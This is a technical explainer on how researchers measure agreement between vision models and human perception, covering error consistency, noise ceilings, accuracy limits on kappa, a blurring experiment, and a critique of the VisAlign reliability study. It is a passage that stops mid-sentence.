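In a common test of representational alignment, people see three pictures, such as a bear, a dog and a truck, and pick the odd one out. If they pick the truck, researchers check whether the network's representations of the bear and the dog are closer to each other than either is to the truck's. The score is the share of triplets on which the network's odd one out matches the human choice.

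Comparisons with the brain are harder because no unit in a network corresponds to a particular electrode or point in a brain scan. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing distances between images. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses it in a typical way:

1. Record the pattern of activity that each image produces, in the network and in the brain.
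2. Within each system, calculate the distance between every two images as one minus the correlation between their patterns.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

Agreement is high if, in both systems, a bear and a dog produce similar patterns and a bear and a truck produce different ones.

The other main method fits a regression that predicts brain activity from the network's activity. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against confusing its results with similarity scores. Good predictions show that the network contains the information needed to reconstruct the brain activity, whereas a high similarity score shows that the two systems organise the information in the same way. The regression also tests only one direction, so a network may predict the brain well even when the brain does not predict the network.

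Brain-Score, a widely used public benchmark, combines dozens of tests. Some compare a network with recordings from four visual areas of the primate brain (V1, V2, V4 and IT). Others are behavioural, including error consistency on the model-vs-human data. A model's overall score is the average of its neural and behavioural scores.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree about difficult images, so no model can match all of them. A model's raw agreement score means little until we know how well people agree among themselves, which researchers call the noise ceiling.

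Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) estimate the ceiling on agreement in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of classifiers disagreed and collected ten people's answers to each. Each image had two possible labels, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. For the lower bound of the ceiling, they predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine and were right 85.9% of the time. For the upper bound, they used the majority of all ten and were right 88.1% of the time. The upper bound is slightly too generous because each person's own answer helps to decide the majority.

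They then tested 17 classifiers that had not been used to make the images. The best agreed with people on 73.2% of trials. That is less than half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, but almost two thirds of the way from guessing to the lower bound of the ceiling. The second comparison is fairer, because even the majority answer of nine other people did not perfectly predict a person's answers.

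The ceiling also depends on whether we compare the model with a majority or with individuals. Two individuals in this experiment agreed on 81.3% of the images they had both seen, while a classifier and an individual agreed on 67.3% on average. A majority predicts people's answers better than any one person does, because individual mistakes cancel out. A model that always gave the majority answer would therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another. Most studies of error consistency use agreement between individuals as their ceiling, so that ceiling is a reference level that a model could in principle exceed.

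A common correction for error consistency, used by Brain-Score, is to divide a model's κ with people by the κ that people reach with one another on the same images. A model's κ of 0.31 is 78% of the human level if people reach 0.40 with one another, but only 39% if they reach 0.80. Xu and colleagues (2026) divide in the same way after averaging error consistency with misclassification agreement. They leave out the most extreme distortions because people perform at chance on them and hardly agree with one another, so there is no meaningful human level to divide by.

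By this standard, no model in their study came close to the human level. Part of the gap may arise because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. Klein and colleagues point out that people's accuracies on the model-vs-human images are closer to one another than to the models', so we should expect κ to be higher between people than between people and models, even before considering how either recognises objects.

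### How precise are the scores?

A few different answers to individual images can noticeably change error consistency (κ). Most studies nevertheless reported κ without a margin of error until Klein and colleagues showed how to calculate one by bootstrapping. From an experiment with N images, they draw N images at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. They do this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

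The ranges are wide. For the worked example with 100 images and a κ of 0.31, the interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images. The whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 model-vs-human study was about that large, and each condition in that study had between 160 and 640 images. The estimates are worst when accuracy is very high or very low. If one observer gets every sampled image right, κ is zero regardless of the other's answers, so small samples also tend to give values that are too low.

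Averaging over many conditions makes the final scores more precise than this, but not precise enough to separate similar models. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the scores of the 52 models in the 2021 study, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They conclude that many of the reported differences between models are not statistically significant. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models, which was the main finding of the 2021 study.

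The order of the models was also fairly stable. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original ranking and the resampled ones averaged 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The data are therefore enough to distinguish a good model from a poor one, but not the fifth-ranked model from the sixth. However, requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict standard. All the models labelled the same images, so a direct test of the difference between two models might detect gaps that comparing their separate intervals does not.

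Results on Brain-Score were less certain. The benchmark does not store models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to estimate the intervals from the published scores and an assumption about each model's accuracy. One model clearly ranked first for error consistency, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

For future experiments they recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and images hard enough to bring accuracy down to about 75%, and in any case below 90%. Precision also matters when testing the link with reliability, because random error in one of two quantities weakens the correlation between them. A study with noisy agreement scores could therefore miss a real connection. It could also find, just by chance, that the model with the higher agreement score is more reliable.

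### Do different measures rank models alike?

If all these measures captured one underlying quality, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* using results from Brain-Score. Across the 80 models with scores on all 69 measures, the average correlation between two measures was only 0.198. Some neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

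Measures of the same kind generally agreed more with each other than with measures of other kinds. Behavioural measures correlated strongly with one another, especially those based on the model-vs-human data. But agreement on odd-one-out judgements, also a behavioural measure, correlated more strongly with similarity to V1, an early visual area that responds to simple features such as edges, than with other behavioural measures. A measure comparing the parts of an image that people and networks rely on had no significant correlation with any other measure.

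These last two results come from only 42 models, 13 of which were variants of a single small network, and most of the individual correlations were not significant. Noise probably explains part of the disagreement, since two imprecise measures will correlate weakly even if they capture the same thing. Ahlert and colleagues assume that the measures are sound and conclude that likeness to human vision has several separate dimensions. We cannot tell from these data how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from real differences.

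Combining the measures into one score does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how one combines them. Behavioural scores vary more between models than neural scores do, so they dominate the Brain-Score average. They explained 95% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33% for the neural scores. The two best models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the neural tests. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks on the separate measures instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated at 0.47 with the official one.

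Anyone who claims that human-like models are more reliable has to specify how they measured agreement, because a researcher who tried ten measures and reported only the one that best matched reliability could easily find a connection by chance.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) measured agreement with brain activity alone. It compared a broad range of vision models with brain scans of people watching short videos, using both representational similarity analysis and a prediction measure. The V-JEPA 2 family of models, which learns from unlabelled video, scored best on both measures. For most brain areas, however, several quite different models scored about as well as the best one.

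*Only Brains Align with Brains* then applied a stricter test. Each brain area resembles some areas more closely than others, and a model that truly matches one area should show the same pattern of resemblances. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

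## Can agreement be separated from accuracy?

Error consistency (κ) corrects for the overlap that two observers' accuracies would produce by chance, and *Beyond Accuracy* describes it as "disentangled from accuracy". But κ still depends on accuracy, because two observers who make very different numbers of errors cannot make all the same errors. OOD accuracy is itself part of reliability, so if κ partly reflects accuracy, a correlation between κ and reliability may add little new information.

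### The upper limit on κ

Suppose a person labels a share a of the images correctly and a model labels a larger share b correctly. Even if every one of the model's errors falls on an image that the person also gets wrong, the person makes further errors on a share b − a of the images. On those images one of them is right and the other wrong, so they cannot overlap. The same holds with the roles reversed, which gives

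p_obs ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

Putting this largest possible overlap into the formula for κ gives the limit

κ_max = (1 − |a − b| − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp), where p_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

In the earlier example, the person was right on 72% of the images and the model on 78%. Their overlap can be at most 0.94, and chance alone would produce 0.623, so κ can be at most (0.94 − 0.623) / 0.377, or about 0.84. If the model were right on 98% instead, the overlap could be at most 0.74 and chance alone would produce 0.711, so κ could be at most about 0.10.

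| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ with a person at 72% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.74 |
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 78% | 0.84 |
| 87% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 98% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 |

A mediocre model at 50% and a much better one at 87% have the same limit.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a simpler limit that uses only the difference d between the two accuracies:

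κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

This upper bound is exact only when the two accuracies are equally far above and below 50%. For accuracies of 72% and 98%, it gives a κ of 0.51, about five times the true maximum. It is still useful for checking published results. Qian and colleagues reanalysed the answers to edge drawings in the model-vs-human data and found that κ was low where two observers' accuracies were far apart. They conclude that the low agreement between networks and people is at least partly due to differences in accuracy.

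In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, models with larger training sets made more human-like errors. Those models were also more accurate on unusual images, which brought their accuracy closer to that of people and gave κ more room to rise. Qian and colleagues suggest that this could explain the result, but they do not test how much of the improvement it accounts for.

To avoid the problem, Klein and colleagues considered dropping conditions from the model-vs-human benchmark when a model's accuracy was far from people's. They rejected the idea because each model would be left with a different set of conditions, and the models' scores would no longer be comparable.

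### Copied answers

The copying model of Klein and colleagues makes this dependence precise. When the two accuracies are equal, κ is simply the share of results copied from the person, p_copy. They prove a second proposition for unequal accuracies:

κ = p_copy × f.

When each answer counts simply as right or wrong, the factor is

f = 2a(1 − a) / (a + b − 2ab),

where a is the person's accuracy and b is the model's overall accuracy, including the copied answers.

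Suppose two models each copy 20% of a person's results, but one is 60% accurate and the other is 90% accurate. If the person is right on 90% of the images, κ is about 0.09 for the first model and 0.20 for the second, so the second appears more than twice as human-like even though both copy equally often. If the person is right on half of the images, f equals one whatever the model's accuracy, and κ is 0.20 for both.

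Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend using images on which people are right half the time. In their practical advice, they suggest an accuracy of 75%. At that level the distortion is moderate, and the same two models would have κ values of 0.17 and 0.25.

Their advice makes κ easier to interpret but does not remove its upper limit. If a model makes ten errors on 100 images and a person makes 50, copying 20% of the person's results already accounts for all ten of the model's errors, so the model cannot copy any more. A very accurate model will therefore have a low κ even on ideally chosen images.

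### Imagen and the blurring experiment

A dispute about the image generator Imagen shows how much agreement can depend on details that have nothing to do with how a model learned to recognise objects. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. With Imagen, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
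2. Have the model remove the noise once for each class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a bear".
3. Compare each restored picture with the original and choose the class whose picture is closest, after combining the results for many levels of noise.

Such classifiers are called *generative*, while ordinary networks that learn only to separate the classes are called *discriminative*. Although Imagen had not been trained to classify, it achieved the highest κ recorded up to then on the model-vs-human data and almost always classified by shape rather than texture.

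Jaini and colleagues thought that Imagen relied on overall shape rather than fine texture because it had been trained to remove noise. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on images with similar noise and also added noise to the test images. Its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78, which they took as evidence that this style of training was a crucial factor. But its κ fell from 0.21 to 0.18, and its OOD accuracy from 0.56 to 0.43. The experiment may explain Imagen's shape bias, but not its human-like errors.

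Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler difference, which was that Imagen received pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, whereas most networks received 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. They therefore tested a discriminative network, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, on altered images without changing its training. In one version, they shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another, they applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels.

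| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Average person | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images was enough to give the discriminative network a higher κ than Imagen. Blurring them raised its κ further, to halfway between Imagen's and the human level. Moderate blurring also made nearly all the other networks that Wolff and colleagues tested more consistent with people.

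Wolff and colleagues made the "learned filter" in the table by optimising how much to strengthen or weaken each level of detail in the images to maximise agreement with people. The resulting filter kept mostly the coarse structure, much as a blur does. They optimised it on all the benchmark images and kept none back for testing, so the figure of 0.38 may be slightly too high. Removing the coarse structure and keeping the fine detail sharply reduced both accuracy and κ.

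Their explanation is that the human eye and the early stages of vision also filter out detail. The contrast people need to see a pattern depends on how fine the pattern is and how long they look. For a glance of 200 milliseconds, as in the benchmark, a blur of about 2.5 pixels approximates measured human sensitivity. When Wolff and colleagues used the human sensitivity curve itself as the filter, κ was 0.365. On this view, the unfiltered network had access to detail that the participants could hardly see.

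The change in accuracy does not fully explain the gain in agreement. A person at 72% and a model at 78% could in principle reach a κ of 0.84, well above 0.28. If we apply the copying formula to the average scores, the share of copied results rises from about 26% to 37%. This calculation is rough because the benchmark averages κ over many conditions with different accuracies, but it suggests that blurring changed which images the network got wrong as well as how many.

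A buyer who chose between the original and the blurred version by κ would choose the one that makes more mistakes under shift. However, Wolff and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not examine other aspects of reliability, such as calibration and abstention.

### What remains of the case for generative classifiers

The blurring result shows that a network can agree with people more than Imagen does without generative training, but such training may still have an effect. The other two generators that Jaini and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion and Parti, received images of 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels and still had shape biases of 0.93 and 0.92. Low input resolution cannot easily explain those biases. But their κ values were only 0.26 and 0.23, no higher than the 0.28 that CLIP, a discriminative network, reached in the same study. Only Imagen's result therefore supported a generative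 advantage in κ.

These models differ in size, training data and design, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of generative training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the design and data fixed and varied only the training objective. Their networks learned to classify images, to model what images look like, or to do both in varying proportions. κ was highest for mixtures of the two, although it stayed below Imagen's. The purely generative network's lower κ may partly reflect low accuracy, since it was not trained to tell the classes apart. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that agreement with people does not guarantee safety or robustness, because a human-like model can also reproduce human errors.

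Generative classifiers may be reliable for reasons unrelated to human-like errors. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested them on changes such as a move to a new hospital, but did not measure agreement with people. On microscope images of tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data, their generative classifier was 90.8% accurate, compared with 78.3% for the best discriminative one. On three other image collections, its advantage ranged from half a percentage point to more than 46 points. They argue that a network that must model the whole image cannot rely only on an accidental clue, such as the way one hospital stains its slides. Wolff and colleagues' explanation of Imagen's agreement does not weaken this argument.

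### The frontier between accuracy and agreement

A very accurate model cannot have a high κ. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and κ, which they call the frontier, for the model-vs-human benchmark.

They treated each condition, such as one strength of blur, separately. If a model gets exactly k images right, its accuracy is fixed, and κ becomes a sum in which each correctly labelled image has a weight. Images that more people got right have higher weights, so κ is highest when the model is right on the k images with the highest weights. Repeating this for every possible k gives the highest κ at each accuracy. They then combined the results for all 46 conditions using the benchmark's averaging method.

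The highest attainable κ is 0.674, and a model can reach it only with an OOD accuracy of 0.67. This maximum κ is well above the κ of 0.43 between people, for the same reason that a majority predicts people's answers better than any one person does. Above an accuracy of 0.67, the highest possible κ falls as accuracy rises, and tends to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The best filtered network has a κ of 0.38, still far below the maximum for its accuracy, so agreement could improve without a loss of accuracy.

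Wolff and colleagues believe that the conflict has a cause besides the arithmetic. In their view, a machine that recognises images people cannot must be using features that people do not use, and they expect this to make its behaviour less human-like in general. This is a hypothesis, whereas the decline in the highest possible κ follows from the formula alone.

### Why one straight line can mislead

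As a weak model approaches human accuracy, its κ with people can rise because the model and people make increasingly similar numbers of errors. If the model keeps improving past human accuracy, κ must eventually fall. Some models have already exceeded human accuracy on LAION-C.

The formula does not determine exactly where κ begins to fall. If a person's accuracy is 72%, a κ of 0.30 remains possible until the model's accuracy reaches about 94%. In practice, κ may begin to fall sooner. Wolff and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models tended to have their highest κ when their OOD accuracy matched that of people.

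The correlation between agreement and accuracy therefore depends on which models a study includes. It could be strongly positive among weak models and negative among very strong ones. A mixture of the two might show no correlation, even if agreement and accuracy closely followed a curve. Old studies are a poor guide to current models because most of the networks they tested were worse than people on distorted images.

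The same problem affects individual scores. A κ of 0.10 could come from a poor model whose errors are almost unrelated to people's, or from a model that is right on 98% of the images and errs only where a person with 72% accuracy also errs. The second model agrees with the person as much as its accuracy allows, and it is far more reliable than the first on this set of images.

Adjusting statistically for accuracy, for example by partial correlation, helps only if the adjustment allows for the curved relationship between accuracy and agreement. A standard adjustment assumes a straight line and would leave part of the effect of accuracy in the agreement score. Comparing models of nearly equal accuracy avoids this assumption.

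### Models with equal accuracy

Models with nearly the same accuracy often differ widely in their agreement with humans (κ). On the model-vs-human data, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, an extended version of ImageNet, had an OOD accuracy of 0.73 and a κ of 0.21. CLIP and Imagen both had an accuracy of 0.71, with κ values of 0.28 and 0.31. OpenCLIP with blurred images had an accuracy of 0.72 and a κ of 0.37. Overall accuracy therefore cannot account for these differences in agreement.

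Matching models by average accuracy is imperfect, because models with equal averages can do well on different kinds of images. Jaini and colleagues found that Imagen roughly matched people on blurred images but did much worse on rotated ones. κ depends on the accuracy in each condition, so its limits within a condition may differ between two models with the same average.

The silhouette test in *More Accurate, Less Human* avoids this difficulty because it has only one condition. ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, each got 76.2% of the silhouettes right. The κ value with people was 0.218 for ViT-B/16 and 0.510 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.489 between people. GPT-5.5 mostly failed on silhouettes that people also found hard, while ViT-B/16's errors were much less closely related to people's. The test used only 80 images, so the exact size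 of the gap is uncertain.

Across all 45 models in that study, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another.

*More Accurate, Less Human* goes further and overstates how independent κ and accuracy are, arguing that accuracy leaves κ free to vary. It shows that κ is a rescaled covariance, which measures how closely the model's successes follow the share of people who succeed on each image, whereas accuracy is only an average. But when every answer is either right or wrong, the average also determines how much the answers vary. The results of a model that is right on 98% of the images vary very little, so their covariance with people's success rates must be small.

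The argument is much stronger in the middle of the range. The study also reports ordinary correlations, which adjust for how much each model's results vary. SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions, was 83.8% accurate and had a correlation of 0.53 with people's success on each image. Claude Opus 4.6 was 77.5% accurate and had a correlation of 0.81. Their κ values were 0.365 and 0.589, so most of the gap in agreement between the two models remains after the adjustment.

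κ therefore contains information that accuracy does not, at least among models of moderate accuracy. Whether that information concerns reliability is a separate matter. The silhouette study did not test whether GPT-5.5 coped better than the vision transformer with other kinds of shift, or whether its confidence was more fitting.

### A measure that does not depend on accuracy

Qian and colleagues propose replacing κ with decision variable correlation. For a pair of classes such as cars and boats, they find the direction in a network's internal representation that best separates the two. Each image's position along that direction shows how car-like or boat-like it is for the network. They do the same with brain recordings and correlate the two sets of positions within each class. The measure does not count errors, so two systems can have a high correlation even if one makes many more errors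 than the other.

Researchers compared 43 ImageNet networks with recordings from two macaque monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images. The average correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and 0.29 between a network and a monkey. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Thirteen networks with larger or richer training sets had an average similarity of 0.24, although such training was associated with more human-like errors in the 2021 study.

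This negative relationship does not follow from how the measures are calculated, so it is more informative than a fall in κ at high accuracy would be. But the evidence comes from only two animals and about 100 neurons from each. It also concerns accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and networks that do better on those may or may not be more reliable when the images change.

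## What did the study that proposed agreement as a proxy for reliability find?

Lee and colleagues tested their proposal on VisAlign, a dataset they built for the purpose. Across 40 classification systems, they found a strong correlation between how closely a system matched people's answers and how often it made serious errors. This is the most direct evidence that agreement can serve as a proxy for reliability. However, both measurements used the same images and the same answer key, and the study's tables contain clear exceptions.

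### Ten mammals and eight kinds of image

The dataset has ten classes: tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. Lee and colleagues chose mammals because most people know them and biologists define them precisely, whereas "car" and "truck" have no exact boundary. Two zoologists checked the list. The open test set contains 900 images in eight categories.

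| Group | Kind of image | Number | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must classify | Ordinary photographs | 100 | Name the animal |
| Must classify | Animals in odd places, such as on an iceberg | 100 | Name the animal |
| Must classify | Photographs with small adversarial changes | 100 | Name the animal |
| Must abstain | Other animals, objects and textures | 100 | Abstain |
| Must abstain | Creatures that mix two animals | 100 | Abstain |
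| Must abstain | Close relatives of the ten mammals, such as donkeys | 100 | Abstain |
| Must abstain | Drawings, sculptures and other styles | 100 | Abstain |
| Uncertain | Cropped or corrupted photographs | 200 | Depends on people's answers |

For each uncertain image, 134 online workers chose one of the ten mammals or an option for anything else, including pictures they could not recognise. This last option let them abstain, which participants in the model-vs-human experiments could not do. Lee and colleagues mixed in unrelated pictures, such as a clear photograph of a cup, and discarded the answers of anyone who labelled one of these as a mammal. The remaining workers agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters) of 0.80. Workers mostly hesitated between one animal and abstaining, and hesitated between two or more animals in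 only 8.5% of cases.

The number 134 comes from the same formula that gave 107 radiologists for chest X-rays. When people split evenly on an image, the margin of error is closer to nine percentage points than to the intended five, so the survey is least precise on the most ambiguous images.

Lee and colleagues labelled the other 700 images themselves, without surveying anyone, on the assumption that any competent person would agree with them. That assumption is safe for a clear photograph of a bear but less safe for a drawing of one. Many people would call the drawing a bear, which is correct in the model-vs-human experiments but an error in VisAlign. Lee and colleagues exclude drawings because they see no clear boundary between a drawing and an abstract shape. Someone could claim, for example, that a box on four sticks with a wavy line is an elephant. The rule is reasonable for a dataset,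 but when a network abstains on a drawing, its response matches the rule and not necessarily human perception.

### The distance from people's answers

Each system in the study gives every image eleven scores, one for each mammal and one for abstention, which add up to one. Lee and colleagues compare these scores with people's answers using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

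H = √(1 − Σ √(p_i × q_i)).

Here p_i is the share of people who gave answer i, and q_i is the system's score for that answer. A distance of zero means the two distributions are identical, and a distance of one means they do not overlap.

Suppose that 60% of people call a darkened picture a tiger and 40% abstain, while the system gives 0.9 to "tiger" and 0.1 to abstention. The sum is √(0.6 × 0.9) + √(0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.935, so the distance is √0.065, or about 0.26. "Tiger" is the top answer for both, but the system gives it a higher probability than the share of people who chose it.

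Lee and colleagues average the distance within each of the eight categories, then average the eight results. A lower average means closer agreement with people.

### The reliability score

The reliability score depends on what the system finally does. If its abstention score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise it names the mammal with the highest score. An uncertain image counts as "must classify" if more than half of the people recognised the animal, and as "must abstain" if they did not. Each image then adds one of three amounts to the total:

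- +1 for the right action.
- 0 for a harmless action, such as abstaining on a picture that people can recognise. Correctly naming an animal that most people could not recognise also scores zero.
- −c for a costly error, which means naming the wrong mammal or naming any mammal in a picture that calls for abstention.

Here c is the number of right actions that one error cancels out. The appropriate value depends on how the system is used, and Lee and colleagues report results for 0, 450 and 900. At 900, a single error makes the total negative even if the system handles every other image correctly.

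With c = 0, the score (RS_0) simply counts right actions. For any other cost,

RS_c = RS_0 − c × (number of costly errors),

so anyone can recover the number of errors from the published scores. One system, for example, has a score of 313 at c = 0 and −491,987 at c = 900. It therefore made (313 + 491,987) / 900 = 547 costly errors on 900 images.

### The correlation across 40 systems

Lee and colleagues trained five networks: two transformers (ViT and Swin), two convolutional networks (DenseNet and ConvNeXt) and MLP-Mixer, which is neither. They used 1,250 clear photographs per class, keeping a tenth for validation. Because the training photographs were all clear, seven of the eight test categories involve some kind of distribution shift.

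The study combined each network with eight methods for deciding when to abstain. The simplest, softmax abstention, raises the abstention score when the network spreads its scores evenly over the ten mammals. Nearest-neighbour abstention raises it when the network's internal representation of an image is far from those of the training images. A deep ensemble combines five trained copies of a network and abstains when their scores are uncertain.

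This gave 40 systems. Lee and colleagues plotted each system's average distance against its reliability score at c = 900 and reported a strong correlation but no coefficient. They write that the result "proves" that alignment can serve as a proxy for reliability.

With this penalty, each error subtracted 900, while RS_0 ranged only from 253 to 526, so the plot shows little besides the number of errors. The trend is easy to see in the five systems that used softmax abstention.

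| Network with softmax abstention | Average distance | Costly errors |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.560 | 403 |
| DenseNet | 0.562 | 471 |
| Swin | 0.571 | 502 |
| ViT | 0.629 | 547 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.644 | 515 |

Only the last two are out of order, so the correlation doesn't arise merely from comparing good abstention methods with bad ones. Still, the 40 systems provide less evidence than 40 separate networks would, because eight systems share each network design and training procedure.

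All of these systems were poor. The best of the 40, Swin with nearest-neighbour abstention, made 257 costly errors, and the worst made 635. Most of the errors came from failing to abstain. ViT with softmax abstention, for example, abstained on only 13% of the images where it should have. A correlation among such weak classifiers may not hold among the much stronger ones now in use.

### How much of the correlation is built in?

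On the 700 images without a survey, the answer key treats people as unanimous. One p_i is then 1, the others are 0, and the formula for the distance shrinks to

H = √(1 − √q),

where q is the system's score for the right action. If q is 0.99, the distance is 0.07. If q is 0.5, it is 0.54, and if q is 0.1, it is 0.83. But a system with a low score for the right action is also likely to take a wrong one, which the reliability score then counts as an error. Much the same would happen in an exam if we compared students' confidence in the correct answers with their marks. The two would correlate strongly, but this would tell us little about how the students would do in another exam.

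The distance on these images also ignores which wrong label a system prefers. A network that mistakes bears for gorillas gets the same distance as one that mistakes them for giraffes equally often, although the first mistake is probably more human-like. Lee and colleagues say the distance does take the choice of wrong label into account. In their example, everyone gives the same answer, and two models each give that answer a score of 0.3. One model puts the remaining 0.7 on a single wrong answer, while the other divides it between two. With the standard formula, both have a distance of 0.67. The equation printed in the paper would separate them, but it would also give at least 1.41 for distributions with no overlap. The paper's results reach exactly 1.000 in that case, which fits the standard formula.

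People's actual answers have little influence on the average distance. They are used only for the uncertain images, which are one of eight categories and so determine one eighth of the average. The rest depends on labels the researchers assigned.

For some systems, agreement and accuracy rank the networks identically. Twelve of the 40 systems never abstained, so their RS_0 is the number of animals they named correctly among the roughly 400 images that people could recognise. Five of the twelve used adjusted softmax, a variant of softmax abstention.

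| Network with adjusted softmax | Animals named correctly | Average distance | Costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 312 | 0.650 | 579 |
| Swin | 294 | 0.666 | 597 |
| ConvNeXt | 283 | 0.698 | 598 |
| MLP-Mixer | 260 | 0.723 | 635 |
| ViT | 253 | 0.727 | 634 |

The distance rises at every step as accuracy falls, so ranking these five networks by the number of animals each named correctly would give the same order as ranking them by agreement.

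Abstention affects both scores similarly across all 40 systems. A program that ignored the picture and always abstained with a score of 1 would have a distance of 1 in each of the three "must classify" categories, 0 in each of the four "must abstain" categories, and between 0 and 1 on the uncertain images. Its average distance would therefore be between 0.375 and 0.5. The best of the 40 systems averaged 0.522, so this program would appear more human-like than any of them.

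The program would also appear more reliable. It would make none of the errors that c penalises, so it would score about 500 whatever the value of c, while all 40 systems had negative scores at c = 450 and c = 900. Lee and colleagues accept that at the strictest setting, abstaining on every recognisable animal is better than making one error, but they do not discuss the effect on agreement. Because abstention is the correct response for half of the categories and these systems abstained too rarely, almost any change that made them more cautious could improve both the agreement and reliability scores without making their perception more like ours.

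Lee and colleagues could reply that the overlap is intended, because if the safe action is whatever a competent person would do, a reliable system must agree with people. This view of reliability is coherent and suits images that contain nothing recognisable, but it makes agreement part of reliability by definition. A proxy helps when we can use it to learn about something we have not yet measured, but here the agreement score and the errors come from the same images.

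### Where the two scores separate

Despite the overlap, the two scores need not match exactly. The distance uses all of a system's scores, while the reliability score uses only the final action. Moving the abstention threshold can therefore change the number of serious errors without changing the distance. That number ranges from zero if the system always abstains to several hundred if it never does.

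The clearest exceptions come from another experiment, which Lee and colleagues left out of their plot. They took versions of the five networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze their weights, and trained only a new final layer on the ten mammals. With softmax abstention, ViT's average distance fell from 0.629 to 0.322 and its costly errors from 547 to 174. Better training improved both scores, as one would expect if a common cause explained part of the correlation.

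Changing the abstention method had a different effect.

| ViT trained first on ImageNet | Average distance | Right actions | Harmless actions | Costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax abstention | 0.322 | 710 | 16 | 174 |
| Nearest-neighbour abstention | 0.460 | 639 | 195 | 66 |

Nearest-neighbour abstention agreed less with people than the other system did, but it made 108 fewer harmful errors. It also took the right action on 71 fewer images, mostly because it abstained when it could have named the animal. If c is the harm of a harmful error relative to the benefit of a right action, the two systems are equally reliable at c = 71 / 108, or about 0.66, and nearest-neighbour abstention is better at any higher value. Most safety applications would set c far above that, so a buyer for one of them who chose by agreement would pick the worse system.

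This happened because the more human-like system by this measure, which used softmax abstention, was very close to the answer key on easy images but far from it on images where naming any animal was an error. On ordinary photographs, its average distance from the answer key was 0.064, against 0.399 for the nearest-neighbour method. A system would get a distance of 0.399 by giving the right animal a score of about 0.71, so the nearest-neighbour method was less than fully confident even on easy pictures. Lower confidence raises the distance but seldom leads to a serious error. On creatures that mixed two animals, the distance was 0.760 with softmax abstention and 0.469 with the nearest-neighbour method. On drawings and other styles, the figures were 0.650 and 0.300.

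ViT was one of four exceptions among the five networks with ImageNet training. In these four, the nearest-neighbour method had a larger distance than softmax abstention but made fewer costly errors. The evidence is strongest for ViT and Swin, whose distances hardly varied between training runs. DenseNet's average distance with softmax abstention had a standard deviation of 0.223, so its results are much less certain. All the error counts are whole numbers, which suggests that the reliability scores come from single runs, whereas most of the distances are averages of five.

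Errors can even fall sharply with no change in agreement. Lee and colleagues gave some networks a round of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, before the usual training on mammals. For a deep ensemble of DenseNets, one such method, SimCLR, reduced costly errors from 467 to 258 but left the average distance at 0.545. The average stayed the same because the distance rose from about 0.20 to 0.45 on images that the system should classify and fell from about 0.80 to 0.61 on images where it should abstain. Errors still fell because the original ensemble had made most of its errors by failing to abstain.

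The general trend holds despite these exceptions. In each of the five networks with ImageNet training, the two methods that never abstained made the most costly errors, sometimes tied with another method, and were among the three furthest from people's answers. The average distance can therefore identify a system that labels everything. It is much less dependable for choosing between two systems that both sometimes abstain, the choice a careful buyer is more likely to face.

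### What a fair test would need

A better test would separate the images used for the two measurements and hold accuracy fixed. It could proceed as follows:

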